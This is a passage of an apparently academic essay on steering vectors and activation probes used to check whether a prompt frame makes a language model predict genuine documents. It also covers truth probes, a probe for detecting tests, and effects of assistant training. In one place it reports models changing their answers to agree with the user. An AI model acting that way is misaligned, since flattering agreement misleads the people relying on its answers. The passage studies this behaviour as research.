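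Readers notice the effects of steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of text steered towards different emotions. The effects on Llama-3 were statistically significant for every emotion.

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered along a direction more closely related to whether a human or a machine wrote the text. In each of 11 languages, they subtracted the average activations on machine-translated versions of texts from those on the human originals. They then steered four assistant models in the human direction while the models wrote training examples for text classifiers. Steering raised the classifiers' average F1 by 2.0 to 4.6 points over the same prompts without steering when the prompts had no examples, and by 0.7 to 3.0 points when they did, so it can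 improve on prompting alone. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers chose the best strength for each case on validation data. The F1 gains also don't show that the steered text reads as more human.

### Checking a frame with a probe

The output may not show that a frame has failed, because a language model can write a fluent paper whether it is predicting the work of a researcher or a novelist. A researcher could train a probe on real court opinions, news reports, novels and forum threads, then try several frames and keep the one whose activations score most like a real court opinion. The researcher could also track the score through the model's output to catch a gradual drift towards another genre. A second probe could detect signs of machine writing.

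The main objection is that an imitation can have the same register as a genuine text. A mock bulletin in a novel reads like news, so a news probe should give it a high score. The documents in the 2040 table would be just as hard to tell apart, because a sober abstract looks like a research paper whether it comes from fiction, a misdated file or a test.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that truth probes trained on facts about the real world also work on facts about fictional worlds, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A high score can therefore mean that a statement is true only within a story.

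A researcher could instead train a probe on real and satirical news reports. This might work for news from 2019, but no genuine papers from 2040 exist to train on. The probe would have to learn the difference between real and fictional papers from earlier years, and nobody could check whether it still worked for 2040.

The same probe score can also mean different things on different inputs, as happened when Devbunova applied a probe for detecting tests to ordinary requests in benchmark format. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes truth probes that were nearly perfect on simple statements but got almost every negated statement backwards in some early layers. The reversals during role-play are more worrying for this use, because a probe that passed tests on short prompts could become wrong partway through a conversation.

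Finally, the output may not depend on what the probe reads, so each direction's effect on the output has to be tested separately. Ying and colleagues found one direction that separated true from false statements across all their datasets, but steering along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth made it better. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including styles, and found that how well a vector separated examples did not predict how well it steered. However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports that steering pretrained models from false towards true raised the probability of the right answer, even after misleading sentences.

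Probes are better for detecting that a frame has failed than for confirming that it has worked. A user has good reason to rewrite a prompt meant as a court opinion if it scores like a forum thread, but even if it scores like a court opinion, the model may still be predicting an imitation of one.

Where genuine documents exist, a researcher could test a frame more directly, without a probe, by taking real reports and parodies with similar openings, putting the same frame above both, and measuring the probability the model assigns to each continuation. A good frame should raise the probability of the real continuations relative to that of the parodies.

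### What assistant training changes

Most of the experiments on prompts used assistant models, so the results may reflect how well a model follows instructions rather than how it infers a document's source. Weller and colleagues compared two 11-billion-parameter models. Asking for information from Wikipedia roughly doubled the Wikipedia score of FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, but made almost no difference to the score of a version of T5 trained only to continue text. The test was hard for the second model because real Wikipedia articles don't begin with a question and an instruction. A prompt made of an article's title and first sentence would have been fairer.

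Assistant training can also give a model a new fixed answer. Across ten prompts, the year that the base version of OLMo2-1B gave varied with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on conversations, the model always gave 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in the fine-tuning data to make this answer 2041, the model gave 2041 and its verb tenses moved to 2040. With a shift of 200 years, it gave 2223, but its tenses stayed at 2022. Changing the training data therefore moved the tenses to a nearby year, which the system prompt had failed to do, but not to a distant one.

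A probe may also work less well after a model is trained to be an assistant. Ying and colleagues applied probes trained on other kinds of truth to cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. The AUC was 0.74 for the base versions of two Llama models but 0.62 and 0.59 for their assistant versions.

The chat format is also a frame around everything the user writes. If a user pastes the opening of a court opinion, a base model should continue it, whereas an assistant may summarise it or ask what the user needs. The assistant will probably write a continuation if asked, but the text is then an AI system's response to a request, which is the kind of text Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. They think a fine-tuned model may still work as a predictor of documents, but they are unsure whether this is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback.
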